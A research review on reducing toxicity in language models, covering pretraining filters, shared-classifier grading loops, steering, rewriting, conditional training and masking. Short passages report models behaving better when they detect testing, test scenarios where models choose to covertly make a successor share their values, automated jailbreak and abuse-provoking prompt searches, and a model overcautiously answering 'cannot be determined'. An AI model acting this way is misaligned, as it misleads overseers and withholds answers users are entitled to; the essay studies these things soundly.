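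- Output filtering. The model wrote up to four continuations, stopping when a separate classifier gave one a very low toxicity score. If none passed, the program returned the least toxic.
- PPLM, the method that did best in the earlier comparison.

Combining all three methods reduced the automatically measured toxicity probability from 44% to 1% on harmless prompts and from 87% to 8% on toxic ones. Output filtering alone reduced it to 5% and 31%.

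Welbl and colleagues then asked people to judge 300 continuations from each model, and at least three annotators rated each continuation. Models with lower average Perspective scores generally seemed less toxic to the annotators too, but the annotators often disagreed with Perspective about individual continuations with high scores. After strong detoxification, they judged most continuations scoring above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Of the outputs scoring above 0.5 from the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

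Some of this disagreement arises because a classifier's flags become less reliable as toxic text becomes rarer, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones. If 10% of a model's outputs are toxic, about 9% of the flagged outputs are mistakes. If detoxification cuts the toxic share to 0.5%, 69% of the flagged outputs are mistakes. The easiest way to improve the score further may then be to stop the model from writing benign sentences that the classifier wrongly flags, such as sentences about gay people.

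Human ratings are imperfect too. The annotators' agreement was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. At that level, averages over hundreds of texts can still be informative, but a single rating of a borderline text is weak evidence.

### Using one classifier to train and to grade

The problem is worse when developers use the same classifier to train a model and to grade it. For example, a developer might remove every document that Perspective flags, train a model on the rest, and then score its outputs with Perspective. Any hate that Perspective misses stays in the training data, and when the model reproduces it, Perspective misses it again, so it doesn't hurt the score. The developer also removes harmless text that Perspective wrongly flags, and the model's score improves because it no longer writes such text.

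Hartmann and colleagues describe this loop in several influential experiments, including DExperts, a detoxification method trained on Perspective's labels and graded with its scores. Welbl and colleagues avoided part of the problem by filtering outputs with a different classifier. However, that classifier was trained on comments from a dataset published by Jigsaw researchers, so it may still have made some of the same mistakes as Perspective. They filtered the training data with Perspective because it best matched the automatic test. Their results are credible because they also collected human ratings.

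### Measuring the cost

Researchers measure how much detoxification harms a language model in several ways. They compute the model's perplexity or log loss on a chosen body of text, compute its KL divergence from a reference model (usually the same model before detoxification), or run downstream tests, which check whether it can still do tasks such as answering questions.

KL divergence counts every change to the model's predictions, including the ones the developer wanted. A large divergence on prompts that invite abuse may mean that the method worked, whereas on recipes and physics questions it is a warning sign, even though some of the changes might be improvements. So a KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts it was measured on.

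The choice of text matters just as much for loss. Welbl and colleagues measured it separately on documents that Perspective scored below 0.1 and those it scored at 0.5 or above:

| Training documents kept | Toxicity probability on harmless prompts | Loss on least toxic text | Loss on most toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
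| 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

With 85% of the documents kept, perplexity rose by about 3% on the least toxic text and 72% on the most toxic. If a fifth of the test text were highly toxic and the rest clean, the average loss would rise by 0.13 nats, compared with 0.03 on clean text alone. The same model would therefore look about four times as damaged on the mixed text, but the extra loss would come from predicting toxic text less well.

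Almost all of the strictest filter's increase in loss on C4 must have come from text that isn't highly toxic, because highly toxic documents make up only about 0.6% of C4 and could add only about 0.005 nats to the average loss there. The model's overall loss was about as high as that of a model less than a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. The filter removed every document with a toxicity score above 0.05, a range that includes some of the "least toxic" group, and this eliminated 78% of the training documents. Training a model on a random 22% of the documents would show how much of the increase came simply from having less variety to learn from.

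The same model's accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Yet when annotators rated the models' continuations for grammar, comprehensibility and consistency, no detoxified model differed from the standard one by more than 4%. Short continuations are probably too easy to reveal the problem, because a model that has lost track of a long passage can still write a grammatical sentence. The LAMBADA result also needs some care, because standard word-prediction tests can themselves contain hate speech. A classifier trained to recognise toxicity from the strictly filtered model's internal activity also did slightly worse, scoring 0.73 on the F1 measure of accuracy, down from 0.78.

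Low loss can also hide a strong bias. Welbl and colleagues prove this for output filtering. Suppose a filter accepts every possible document with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. If the model originally wrote document $x$ with probability $p(x)$, and $a(x)$ is the chance that the filter accepts it, the new probability is

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,a(x)}{Z} \ge \varepsilon\, p(x)$$

where $Z$, the overall acceptance rate, is at most 1. The loss on a document of $n$ tokens can therefore rise by no more than $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/n$ per token. Imagine a terrible filter that rejects 99% of all documents about actresses. On a document of 500 tokens, the extra loss would be at most 0.009 nats per token, or under 1% in perplexity, although the model would almost never write about actresses again. Large gaps in loss between groups are good evidence of bias, but small gaps are poor evidence of fairness.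 In the experiments, the loss from training-data filtering did rise most on text by and about marginalised groups.

### What developers measured in 2026

Developers' own tests now focus on how an assistant responds to requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, has no section on toxic continuations. It covers harmful requests, in single messages and longer conversations, and benign requests on sensitive subjects, to check whether the model refuses too much. For bias, it covers political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions about people.

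Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests, but it gave bad responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt (text that a developer puts before a conversation) improved its behaviour on Anthropic's own website. A score for the model without these instructions can therefore differ from a score for the version the public uses, and neither score measures how well the model could write abuse if someone trained it to.

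BBQ no longer distinguishes recent Claude models by how biased they are, which is what it was built to measure. Claude Opus 4.8, from earlier in 2026, had a bias score close to zero. But accuracy on questions with a clear answer fell from 88% to 81% to 72% over successive models, the last of which was Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 was wrong, it nearly always replied that the answer could not be determined. A developer who looked only at the bias score would miss that the model had become too cautious on these questions.

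RealToxicityPrompts is probably no longer much use for comparing leading models either. By 2021, Welbl and colleagues had reduced the toxicity probability on harmless prompts to 1%, and at that level classifier errors can easily outweigh real differences between models. The prompts may still be useful for base models. Anthropic (2026) added harder safeguard tests for Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

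Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automatic test, run on several companies' models, of whether a model treats opposing political views with equal depth and quality. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. All of these models are now old, and a Claude model did the grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that when GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts as a check, the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of replies as even-handed when one was polite but never did what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score may therefore depend partly on whether an evasive answer counts as bias.

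Recent models can also often tell when someone is testing them. In Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. These audits cover misbehaviour in general, but a model that recognises a toxicity test could presumably be more polite during the test than elsewhere. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

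## Does it help to remove toxic text before training?

Removing toxic text before training makes a base model write less of it. The model also becomes worse at recognising toxic text and, in most experiments, slightly worse at unrelated tasks. It is less clear whether filtering improves the finished assistant, because small models trained on some toxic text were easier to make polite afterwards than models trained on almost none.

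### How document filtering works

To filter out toxic text, a developer scores every document with a program, such as a classifier that estimates how toxic it is. The developer then discards the documents that score above a chosen threshold and trains a new model on the rest. The scoring program can be very simple. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists the filters used for some well-known early models. T5's developers left out every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. Gopher's and Chinchilla's developers used SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit pages, and LaMDA's used safety classifiers.

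Simple filters take little compute to run. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes building an open collection of three trillion tokens with software that needed 122 processor-hours per terabyte to apply a standard set of rules. At that rate, one large machine could filter 200 terabytes of raw text in about five days. Testing whether a threshold was a good choice takes more compute, because it means training one model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text. Most published experiments therefore use small models.

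Welbl and colleagues showed that a model that has seen little abusive text predicts it badly. Filtering therefore makes a model less able to write abuse, as well as less likely to.

### Using a language model as the filter

Filtering with word lists misses hateful pages that contain no slurs and removes harmless pages that quote one. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, tried to avoid both problems by scoring documents with a language model. They wrote four short statements of views they wanted to remove, such as "Antifa is anti-American". A model with 1.5 billion parameters then calculated how likely each statement was to follow the opening of each document. If a statement was a natural continuation, the document probably expressed similar views. They discarded a document if any of the four statements scored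 above a set threshold, which reduced the dataset by 3.7%.

Eleven of the researchers' colleagues at the AI company Cohere read samples of the documents. They judged 9.4% of the flagged documents harmful, compared with 0.7% of the rest, so the scores were of some use in identifying harmful text. But 83% of the flagged documents were harmless, and another 6% described hateful views or argued against them. The discarded pages included a newspaper's rules for reader comments, which asked readers to be civil.

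Ngo and colleagues applied the likelihood filter only to text that had already passed a word-list filter. They then trained models with 355 million parameters on each version of the data.

| Training data | Maximum toxicity | Perplexity on news text | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.93 | 41.3 | 68.0% |
| Word list | 0.88 | 46.7 | 62.2% |
| Word list and likelihood filter | 0.78 | 43.5 | 67.5% |

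The second filter reduced toxicity more than the word list did. It also seemed to undo most of the word list's damage, which is odd because the model trained with both filters had strictly less text to learn from. Ngo and colleagues concluded that the remaining text was of higher quality. That may be part of the explanation, but a gain of five points on LAMBADA is suspiciously large for removing so little text, and some of it could be ordinary variation between training runs.

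They also took the model trained with the word list and trained it further on text that had passed both filters. Its maximum toxicity fell to 0.80, nearly as low as that of the model trained on the filtered text from the start, but its perplexity stayed at about 48. A developer who has already trained a model can therefore get much of the reduction in toxicity without retraining from scratch.

Filtering made prediction worse on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a news benchmark that itself contains hate speech. Ngo and colleagues found that about 2.3% of its test examples contained a word from their list, some of them in openly abusive sentences. A model that had never read such sentences would predict them badly, so a developer who chose models by their score on this benchmark would favour those that predict abuse well.

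However, this explains very little of the gap. In a follow-up with smaller models, the model trained on filtered text had a perplexity of 80.4 on the full benchmark, compared with 73.1 for the model trained on unfiltered text. After the researchers removed the examples containing listed words, the perplexities were 94.3 and 85.7. The filtered model was 10% worse both times, so its disadvantage must have come almost entirely from sentences without any listed words. Filtering with the word list had therefore removed text that was useful for predicting ordinary news.

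### What stricter thresholds cost

In a larger test, Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on five versions of C4, each with documents above a different Perspective score removed. They then fine-tuned each model to answer questions and tested it on datasets from several fields. The last column of the table shows the change in average test score relative to the model trained on all the data.

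| Documents removed | Data kept | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |

The models trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising it, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples of hate speech. The last row of the table shows an "inverse" filter, which removes the least toxic documents. The model trained on the remaining data was the best at recognising toxic text on every dataset that Longpre and colleagues used. They recommend this kind of filter for content moderation models.

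Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that question answering might have dropped because the filtered models had less text to learn from. But their results with a filter for low-quality text give reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation. At its strictest setting, that filter removed 54% of C4, more than any of the toxicity filters, and the average score still went up by 0.7%. The kind of text a filter removes therefore matters at least as much as the amount.

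Perspective flags more than forum abuse. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores were 2.5 times as long as average and scored higher for quality than documents with low toxicity. In the Pile, a more varied collection, books had the most profane and sexual content of any source and also some of the best writing. A filter that removes toxic documents will therefore remove many novels. When Longpre and colleagues left the books out of the Pile, which reduced the data by only 7%, toxic generation fell by 6.2%, toxicity recognition by 1.3%, and question answering by 2.7%. Removing 39% of C4 with the strictest toxicity filter lowered question answering by the same amount.

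Leaving out Wikipedia, about 2% of the Pile, raised toxic generation by 4.2%. The amount of toxic text in the data was presumably almost unchanged, so the share of calm, factual text seems to matter too. These effects are small, and results for individual question categories rose and fell irregularly as the filters became stricter, so the trend across the five thresholds is more trustworthy than any one number.

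### A case where stricter filtering helped

Soldaini and colleagues got the opposite result. They trained two small classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual content, and removed every sentence that scored above a threshold. A loose threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text, and a strict one of 0.0004 removed between 29% and 35%. They then trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on each version and tested them on tasks such as common-sense reasoning. The models trained on the strictly filtered text generally did better. They still chose the loose threshold for the final dataset, because the strict one would have left too few tokens.

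The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Soldaini and colleagues removed single sentences and kept the rest of the page, whereas Longpre and colleagues discarded a whole novel for its strong language. Soldaini and colleagues also started from rawer web text, and they stopped each training run at 150 billion tokens, so the model with the strict filter trained on as much text as the other. A threshold as low as 0.0004 keeps only sentences that the classifier scores as almost certainly harmless. Such a filter may remove a lot of advertising and garbled text along with the abuse, and so work partly as a quality filter.

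Soldaini and colleagues measured their models' perplexity, or how badly they predicted text, separately on many sources, including 4chan, the social network Gab, a set of "manosphere" forums, and tweets in African American English. A developer may be happy for a model to predict Gab posts badly, but should worry if it gets worse at predicting the tweets. Averaged over these sources, models trained on a single collection of web pages, such as C4, had higher perplexity than models trained on the Pile or Dolma, which also contain books, code and academic papers. Toxicity filtering can't be the only cause, since C4 also lacks those other kinds of writing. But the result shows that a model trained only on a clean collection of web pages can be bad at predicting much of what people write.

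### Can toxic data make a better model?

All these experiments tested models soon after pretraining. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should judge a dataset by the model it produces after post-training. They propose that training on more toxic text gives a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which makes the toxicity easier to remove later.

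Their argument starts from how networks store information. A network often represents a feature of the text, such as whether it is in French, as a direction in the space of its internal activity. If there are more features than dimensions, some of the directions must overlap, and pushing the activity along one of them also changes others. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other feature:

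$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length one. A value of 0 means the feature's direction has no overlap with any other feature's, and a value of 1 means it shares its direction completely with another feature. With $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, the largest value across the features must be at least $\sqrt{(N-M)/((N-1)M)}$.

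Li and colleagues tested the idea on a tiny network with a four-dimensional internal state. The training data came from three artificial sources, each of which cycled through the same four symbols by its own rule, making 12 features in all. For 12 features in four dimensions, the formula gives a minimum entanglement of 0.43. They made one source rare and gradually increased its share of the data, training ten networks at each level. The features of the common sources had an entanglement of about 0.8. Those of the rare source started higher and fell towards that level as its share grew.

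If toxicity behaves like the rare source, a model trained on very clean text will store it in a direction shared with unrelated features, and suppressing toxicity will damage those features too. To test this, Li and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added 4chan text in steps of 5%, from 0% to 25%, for totals of 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice. The added text had little effect on general ability. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, stayed between 31% and 33%, though that is not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

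They then looked for toxicity inside the models with probes, simple classifiers meant to detect a feature from a network's internal activity. They trained one probe on each attention head (a small unit that carries information between tokens), using 8,960 ToxiGen sentences that people had rated. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one, but that model also had more heads with highly accurate probes. Those heads matter most because the steering method that Li and colleagues used changes only the 30 heads with the most accurate probes, shifting their activity away from toxicity by a fixed amount while the model writes.

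The model with 10% 4chan text in its training data responded best to steering, and the next table compares it with the clean model. Perspective scored the toxicity of their responses to prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured the loss on ordinary web text.

| Model | Loss | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no steering | 2.60 | 41.4 | 31.2 |
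| Clean, weak steering | 2.63 | 36.3 | 24.8 |
| Clean, medium steering | 2.72 | 28.3 | 20.4 |
| Clean, strong steering | 2.88 | 19.8 | 13.3 |
| 10% 4chan, no steering | 2.62 | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 2.65 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 2.85 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 3.23 | 2.6 | 7.1 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model. At every steering strength, it was less toxic than the clean model on ToxiGen, and it was also less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. But the same nominal strength raised the 4chan model's loss more. Strong steering raised it by 0.61 nats, compared with 0.28 for the clean model, so it is fairer to compare the two at equal loss.

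With light steering, the 4chan model is still less toxic than the clean model on both tests. At a loss of 2.65, it scored 16.3 on ToxiGen and 20.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the clean model scored 36.3 and 24.8 at a loss of 2.63. With heavier steering, the 4chan model is better only on ToxiGen, where it scored 8.2 at a loss of 2.85 and the clean model scored 19.8 at 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, it scored 14.3 and the clean model 13.3, but the clean model's loss was slightly higher. Linear interpolation between the clean model's results gives about 14.7 at a loss of 2.85, which makes that test roughly a tie.

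Li and colleagues also report that steered models resist attack better. They ran an automatic search for prompts that would make a model comply with 200 harmful requests. With strong steering, the search succeeded on 46% of requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. This is weak evidence because the difference is only 15 requests. Strong steering had also raised the 4chan model's perplexity by 84%, so it may have failed to give harmful answers partly because it had become worse at writing in general.

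The results after ordinary post-training matter more than the steering results, because post-training is the usual way to turn a base model into an assistant. With supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers), the 4chan text hardly helped. Toxicity scores fell from 39.3 to 37.6 on ToxiGen and from 28.0 to 25.8 on RealToxicityPrompts, and the loss was 0.03 higher. With preference training, the gains were large. The clean model scored 38.9 and 29.7, while the model with 10% 4chan text scored 27.5 and 13.0, with a loss 0.02 higher. The model with 5% was less toxic than the clean one on both tests and had a slightly lower loss. This is probably the best evidence for the paper's claim, because toxicity fell without making the model worse at predicting text.

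### Why might it work, and would it work at scale?

The results fit the idea that toxic data gives toxicity a clearer representation, but they don't establish it. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the tiny network. In the larger models, the ability to recognise toxic text kept improving as the share of 4chan text rose to 25%, but steering worked best at 10%, so a clearer representation can't be the only thing that matters.

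Another possible explanation is that 4chan is easy to tell apart from C4. Its posts have their own slang and format, so a model may learn to represent "4chan or not" as one feature. Steering away from that feature would then remove most of the toxicity the model learned from 4chan. Toxic text on the wider web is mixed in with novels, news comments and arguments about football, and might be harder to separate. Training a model on C4 plus the same amount of harmless forum posts would help to distinguish the two explanations, but Li and colleagues did not do this.

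It is also unclear what 10% would mean for a large model. In these experiments it came to roughly two billion tokens of 4chan. That is less than 0.1% of a three-trillion-token dataset, which would probably contain that much toxic text even after filtering. If the benefit depends on the amount of toxic text, large models already get it and developers need not add any. If it depends on the proportion, developers would have to add hundreds of billions of toxic tokens. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the right amount by experiment, and they don't recommend 25%.

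The advice also depends on whether a company publishes its base model. A company that serves only its finished assistant can rely on post-training. If it publishes the base model, users can run that model without steering. In that case, the version trained on data with 10% 4chan text is about 50% more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts than the version trained on clean data.

### Rewriting instead of deleting

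A developer could have a model rewrite toxic documents to keep their information without the toxic language. *Detoxification for LLM* describes a way to do this with two language models. The larger one, with three billion parameters, receives the toxic text and an instruction to rewrite it politely. The smaller one was further trained on hate speech, so it gives high probabilities to hateful words. At each step, the program compares the two models' predictions and lowers the scores of the tokens that the smaller model favours most. It produces several versions of each text and keeps the one that best combines low toxicity with similarity to the original.

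The researchers rewrote a collection of hate speech in this way and fine-tuned existing models on the result. For GPT2-XL, the toxicity probability fell from 54% to 18%. On attacks against disabled people, a category left out of the rewritten data, it fell from 40% to 19%. When the researchers rewrote the text using only the instruction to be polite, without the hateful model, the overall toxicity probability was still 48%.

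The models also wrote worse. The researchers had another model, LLaMA2-7B, compute the perplexity of their output, which indicates how natural the writing was, not how well the models predicted other people's text. For GPT2-XL, this perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5, and the share of distinct word pairs in its output fell from 43% to 22%, so it repeated itself much more. When the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B itself, the perplexity rose from 7.5 to 18.4. They describe the loss of quality as slight, which seems to understate it. They also warn that rewriting can remove sarcasm and emotional force.

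The experiment does not show whether rewriting toxic text is better than deleting it. The researchers did not pretrain a model on rewritten text, and their main comparisons were with other ways of detoxifying a finished model. They also used the same classifier, Detoxify, to choose the rewrites and to grade the models. This is a particular concern for a method that tries to preserve meaning, because a polite version of a racist claim may still be racist, and a classifier that mainly detects rude words would give it a low toxicity score.

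### Does a filter's effect last through post-training?

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, followed the effects of a filter from pretraining to a finished assistant. They filtered out text about AI, which is very different from abusive text, because they were concerned that a model might learn how an AI is supposed to behave from stories about treacherous machines.

In one study, researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered model, they used a list of words and phrases to flag 9.3% of the pretraining data and replaced the flagged documents with repeats of unflagged ones, so that it trained on as much text as the unfiltered model. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often each model chose the bad one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to its own values. The base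 model trained on all the data chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the filtered one 31%.

Identical post-training reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. With no system prompt, the unfiltered models chose the bad action 35% of the time and the filtered models 31%. When the prompt began "You are an AI assistant", the rates were 41% and 31%, so a test without that sentence would have missed most of the remaining benefit. Filtering added little benefit when Tice and colleagues also added invented documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training data. After post-training, models trained with those documents chose the bad action between 7% and 16% of the time, whether or not the researchers had filtered the rest of the data.

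Tice and colleagues also tried adding documents about AI systems behaving badly, and the results partly support Li and colleagues. When they spread these documents throughout pretraining, the base model got worse, choosing the bad action 51% of the time. After post-training, though, it did so only 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the model trained without the documents. When they added the documents only near the end of pretraining, the finished model chose the bad action about 45% of the time, which was worse than the model without them. Bad examples may therefore help only if they appear early in pretraining, though nobody has a good explanation for the difference.

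A toxicity filter might lose more of its effect in post-training than the one Tice and colleagues tested. Their post-training safety examples dealt mostly with toxic and dangerous requests, and hardly at all with the deception and power-seeking in their tests. A filter would add less if post-training targeted the same behaviour.

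## Can a model learn from toxic text without learning to write it?

A developer can keep toxic text in the training data and still get a model that seldom writes it, by changing what training rewards. Labelling the toxic sentences works well and barely reduces accuracy, but anyone who can set the label can still make the finished model write abuse. Leaving toxic words out of the loss avoids teaching the model to write them. Penalising those words can make it very hard to get toxic text from a model, but tends to make the model worse at predicting harmless text.

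### One insult under three training objectives

Suppose the training data includes the forum post "The referee is an idiot. That was never a penalty." A half-trained model might give "idiot" a probability of 0.05 after "The referee is an". Under ordinary next-token prediction, the loss on that token is $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.0, and training raises the probability.

Conditional training puts a label in front of every sentence. A classifier scores the sentence for toxicity, and the program inserts a special token meaning "bad" if the score is above a threshold, or one meaning "good" if it is below. The loss keeps its usual form, with the labels $c$ as part of the text:

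$$L_{\text{cond}} = -\sum_{t} \ln p(w_t \mid w_{<t},\, c_{\le t})$$

The loss on "idiot" is still about 3.0, and training still raises the word's probability, but mainly in sentences that start with the bad label. Insults rarely follow the good label in the training data, so the model learns to give them a low probability there. After training, the developer starts every text with the good label.

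Unlikelihood training turns the lesson round. Let $B$ be the set of tokens in sentences that the classifier flags as toxic:

$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{t \notin B} \ln p(w_t \mid w_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{t \in B} \ln\bigl(1 - p(w_t \mid w_{<t})\bigr)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 1$, the loss on "idiot" is $-\ln 0.95$, or 0.05. This loss shrinks as the probability of "idiot" shrinks, so training pushes that probability towards zero.

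Loss masking simply drops the penalty:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_{t \notin B} \ln p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

Now "idiot" adds nothing to the loss, so the model isn't trained at that position either to write the word or to avoid it.

In all three cases the model still reads the insult before it predicts "That was never a penalty", whereas a filter would have removed the insult or the whole post. Knowing that the first sentence was an angry complaint about a referee makes the second easier to predict, so training rewards the model for representing what the insult means, even when it does not reward writing insults.

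### Labelling every sentence

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues compared ordinary training with five alternatives: conditional training, unlikelihood, filtering, and two ways of giving toxic sentences less weight. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. The open classifier Detoxify scored each training sentence for toxicity. Each finished model then wrote 4,096 short texts without a prompt, and Detoxify scored those too.

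The standard model's average toxicity score was 0.0141. Conditional training reduced it to 0.0011, the lowest of all the objectives. The score was still falling when training ended, so more data might have lowered it further.

The conditionally trained model also kept nearly all of its general ability. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests for which the researchers fine-tuned each model, the standard model averaged 72.1, conditional training 71.4, filtering 71.0 and unlikelihood 68.8. A network with no pretraining scored 53.4. The gap between standard and conditional training is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. On LAMBADA, conditional training did slightly better than standard training, while the unlikelihood model had very low accuracy.

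The two weighting methods did badly. The simpler one multiplies the loss on each sentence by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is minus the toxicity score. With $\beta = 1$, the value used, a sentence with the highest possible toxicity score still gets 37% of the normal weight, so the method's effect on toxicity was small. The weighting methods also had the lowest GLUE scores, 58.2 and 66.0, but the weighting may not be the cause. Both used batches 16 times as large as the other methods did, and so made a sixteenth as many updates to the model. In a parallel experiment on personal information, where the batches were all the same size, the method that had scored 66.0 scored 72.7.

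There are two reasons to be careful with the thirteenfold reduction. Detoxify both labelled the training data and graded the results, so any abuse it doesn't detect would be missed in both. The threshold was also so strict that only about the safest 5% of sentences got the good label. A model that starts from that label imitates this small, bland part of its data, and its writing was somewhat less varied than the standard model's.

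Korbak and colleagues also tested whether the labels had to be there from the start. They switched the standard model to conditional training after either 50% or 90% of its training. Both versions ended up more toxic than the model trained with labels throughout, and the one that switched later was the more toxic of the two. In the experiment on personal information, where a lower score means fewer leaks, the model with labels throughout scored 0.0013, the one with labels for the second half scored 0.0018, and the one with labels for the last tenth scored 0.0023.

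Korbak and colleagues take this as evidence that learning good behaviour from the start is easier than unlearning bad behaviour. That may be right, but the model trained with labels throughout had also seen two to ten times as many labelled sentences, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the labels' timing from the effect of their number. Introducing new labels partway through also made the models temporarily worse. Developers may not need to label everything, though. Google labelled only a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining data, and Korbak and colleagues report that this gave good results for toxicity.

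### The bad label still works

Conditional training teaches a model to write toxic text well and relies on users not to request it. Someone with the model's weights can request it by starting a text with the bad label instead of the good one. When readers raised this objection, Korbak and colleagues confirmed that their models tend to write toxic text after the bad label. The models don't do so every time, because 95% of training sentences had that label and most of them were harmless. A developer could delete the label before publishing the model, but a little further training on abusive text would probably restore the behaviour.

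The objection is much weaker if the developer keeps the weights private, because users then can't change the label. They can still write prompts that work against the label. Korbak and colleagues had a language model write prompts meant to provoke abuse, then used the ones that worked as examples for the next round. Toxicity was still rising after ten rounds, when the best prompts drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the standard model and 0.16 from the model with conditional training.

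This result is expected if a model treats its training text as a mixture of sources, because the good label makes an abusive source less likely and an abusive prompt makes it more likely again. In these attacks, the good label came before the prompt, with no new label before the reply. The training data had a label on every sentence, so repeating the good label just before the reply might have worked better.

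Conditional training achieves some of the four things a developer may want. The model rarely writes toxic text unprompted and should still recognise it. The developer could use it as a toxicity classifier by checking whether a comment is more probable after the bad label or the good one. But the model keeps its full ability to write abuse.

### Reading toxic words without predicting them

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tried to avoid teaching the model to write toxic text at all. Their method, SLUNG, trains normally on the harmless sentences and applies either masking or unlikelihood to the toxic ones.

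The researchers started from OLMo 1B, an open model whose training data had already passed a toxicity filter, and reran the last four billion tokens of its pretraining. They mixed in about 212 million tokens of Reddit documents that had failed the filter. A classifier judged only 34 million of these tokens to be in definitely toxic sentences, with 81 million in possibly toxic ones and 97 million in harmless ones. Masking covered both the possibly and definitely toxic sentences. The unlikelihood penalty covered only the definitely toxic ones, because penalising the possibly toxic ones had made the model slightly worse.

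Wang and colleagues had each model continue 2,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts and used Perspective to score how toxic the continuations were. To test whether the models could recognize toxicity, they trained a probe to separate toxic from harmless comments using each model's internal activity.

The model trained with the ordinary loss, which learned to predict every word of the Reddit documents, wrote the most toxic text by a clear margin. The original OLMo wrote the least but was the worst at recognising toxic comments. The masked and unlikelihood models recognised toxic comments better than the model trained with the ordinary loss. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the improvement must have come from reading the toxic ones. Masking and unlikelihood still gave the best combinations of low toxicity and good recognition after the researchers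 trained all the models to follow instructions.

Wang and colleagues also varied the amount of toxic text, up to 320 million tokens. With both the ordinary loss and masking, models trained on more toxic text were better at recognizing it. They also wrote more of it, but the increase was much smaller with masking. Some increase is expected even with masking, since the classifier presumably misses some toxic text and the model learns from it as usual.

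These results show what the models tend to write. The models always wrote the single most probable next token, so a model that gave an insult a 20% probability at some point would still appear non-toxic if it gave a harmless word 30%. Wang and colleagues left resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) for future work. Their results therefore establish the "not generate" in their title only for ordinary use, and only for a model that had seen little abusive text beforehand.

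They also ran a cleaner test by fine-tuning OLMo 1B on answers about invented authors, which no model could have known beforehand. They treated the authors' names as the forbidden words.

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masking | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% |

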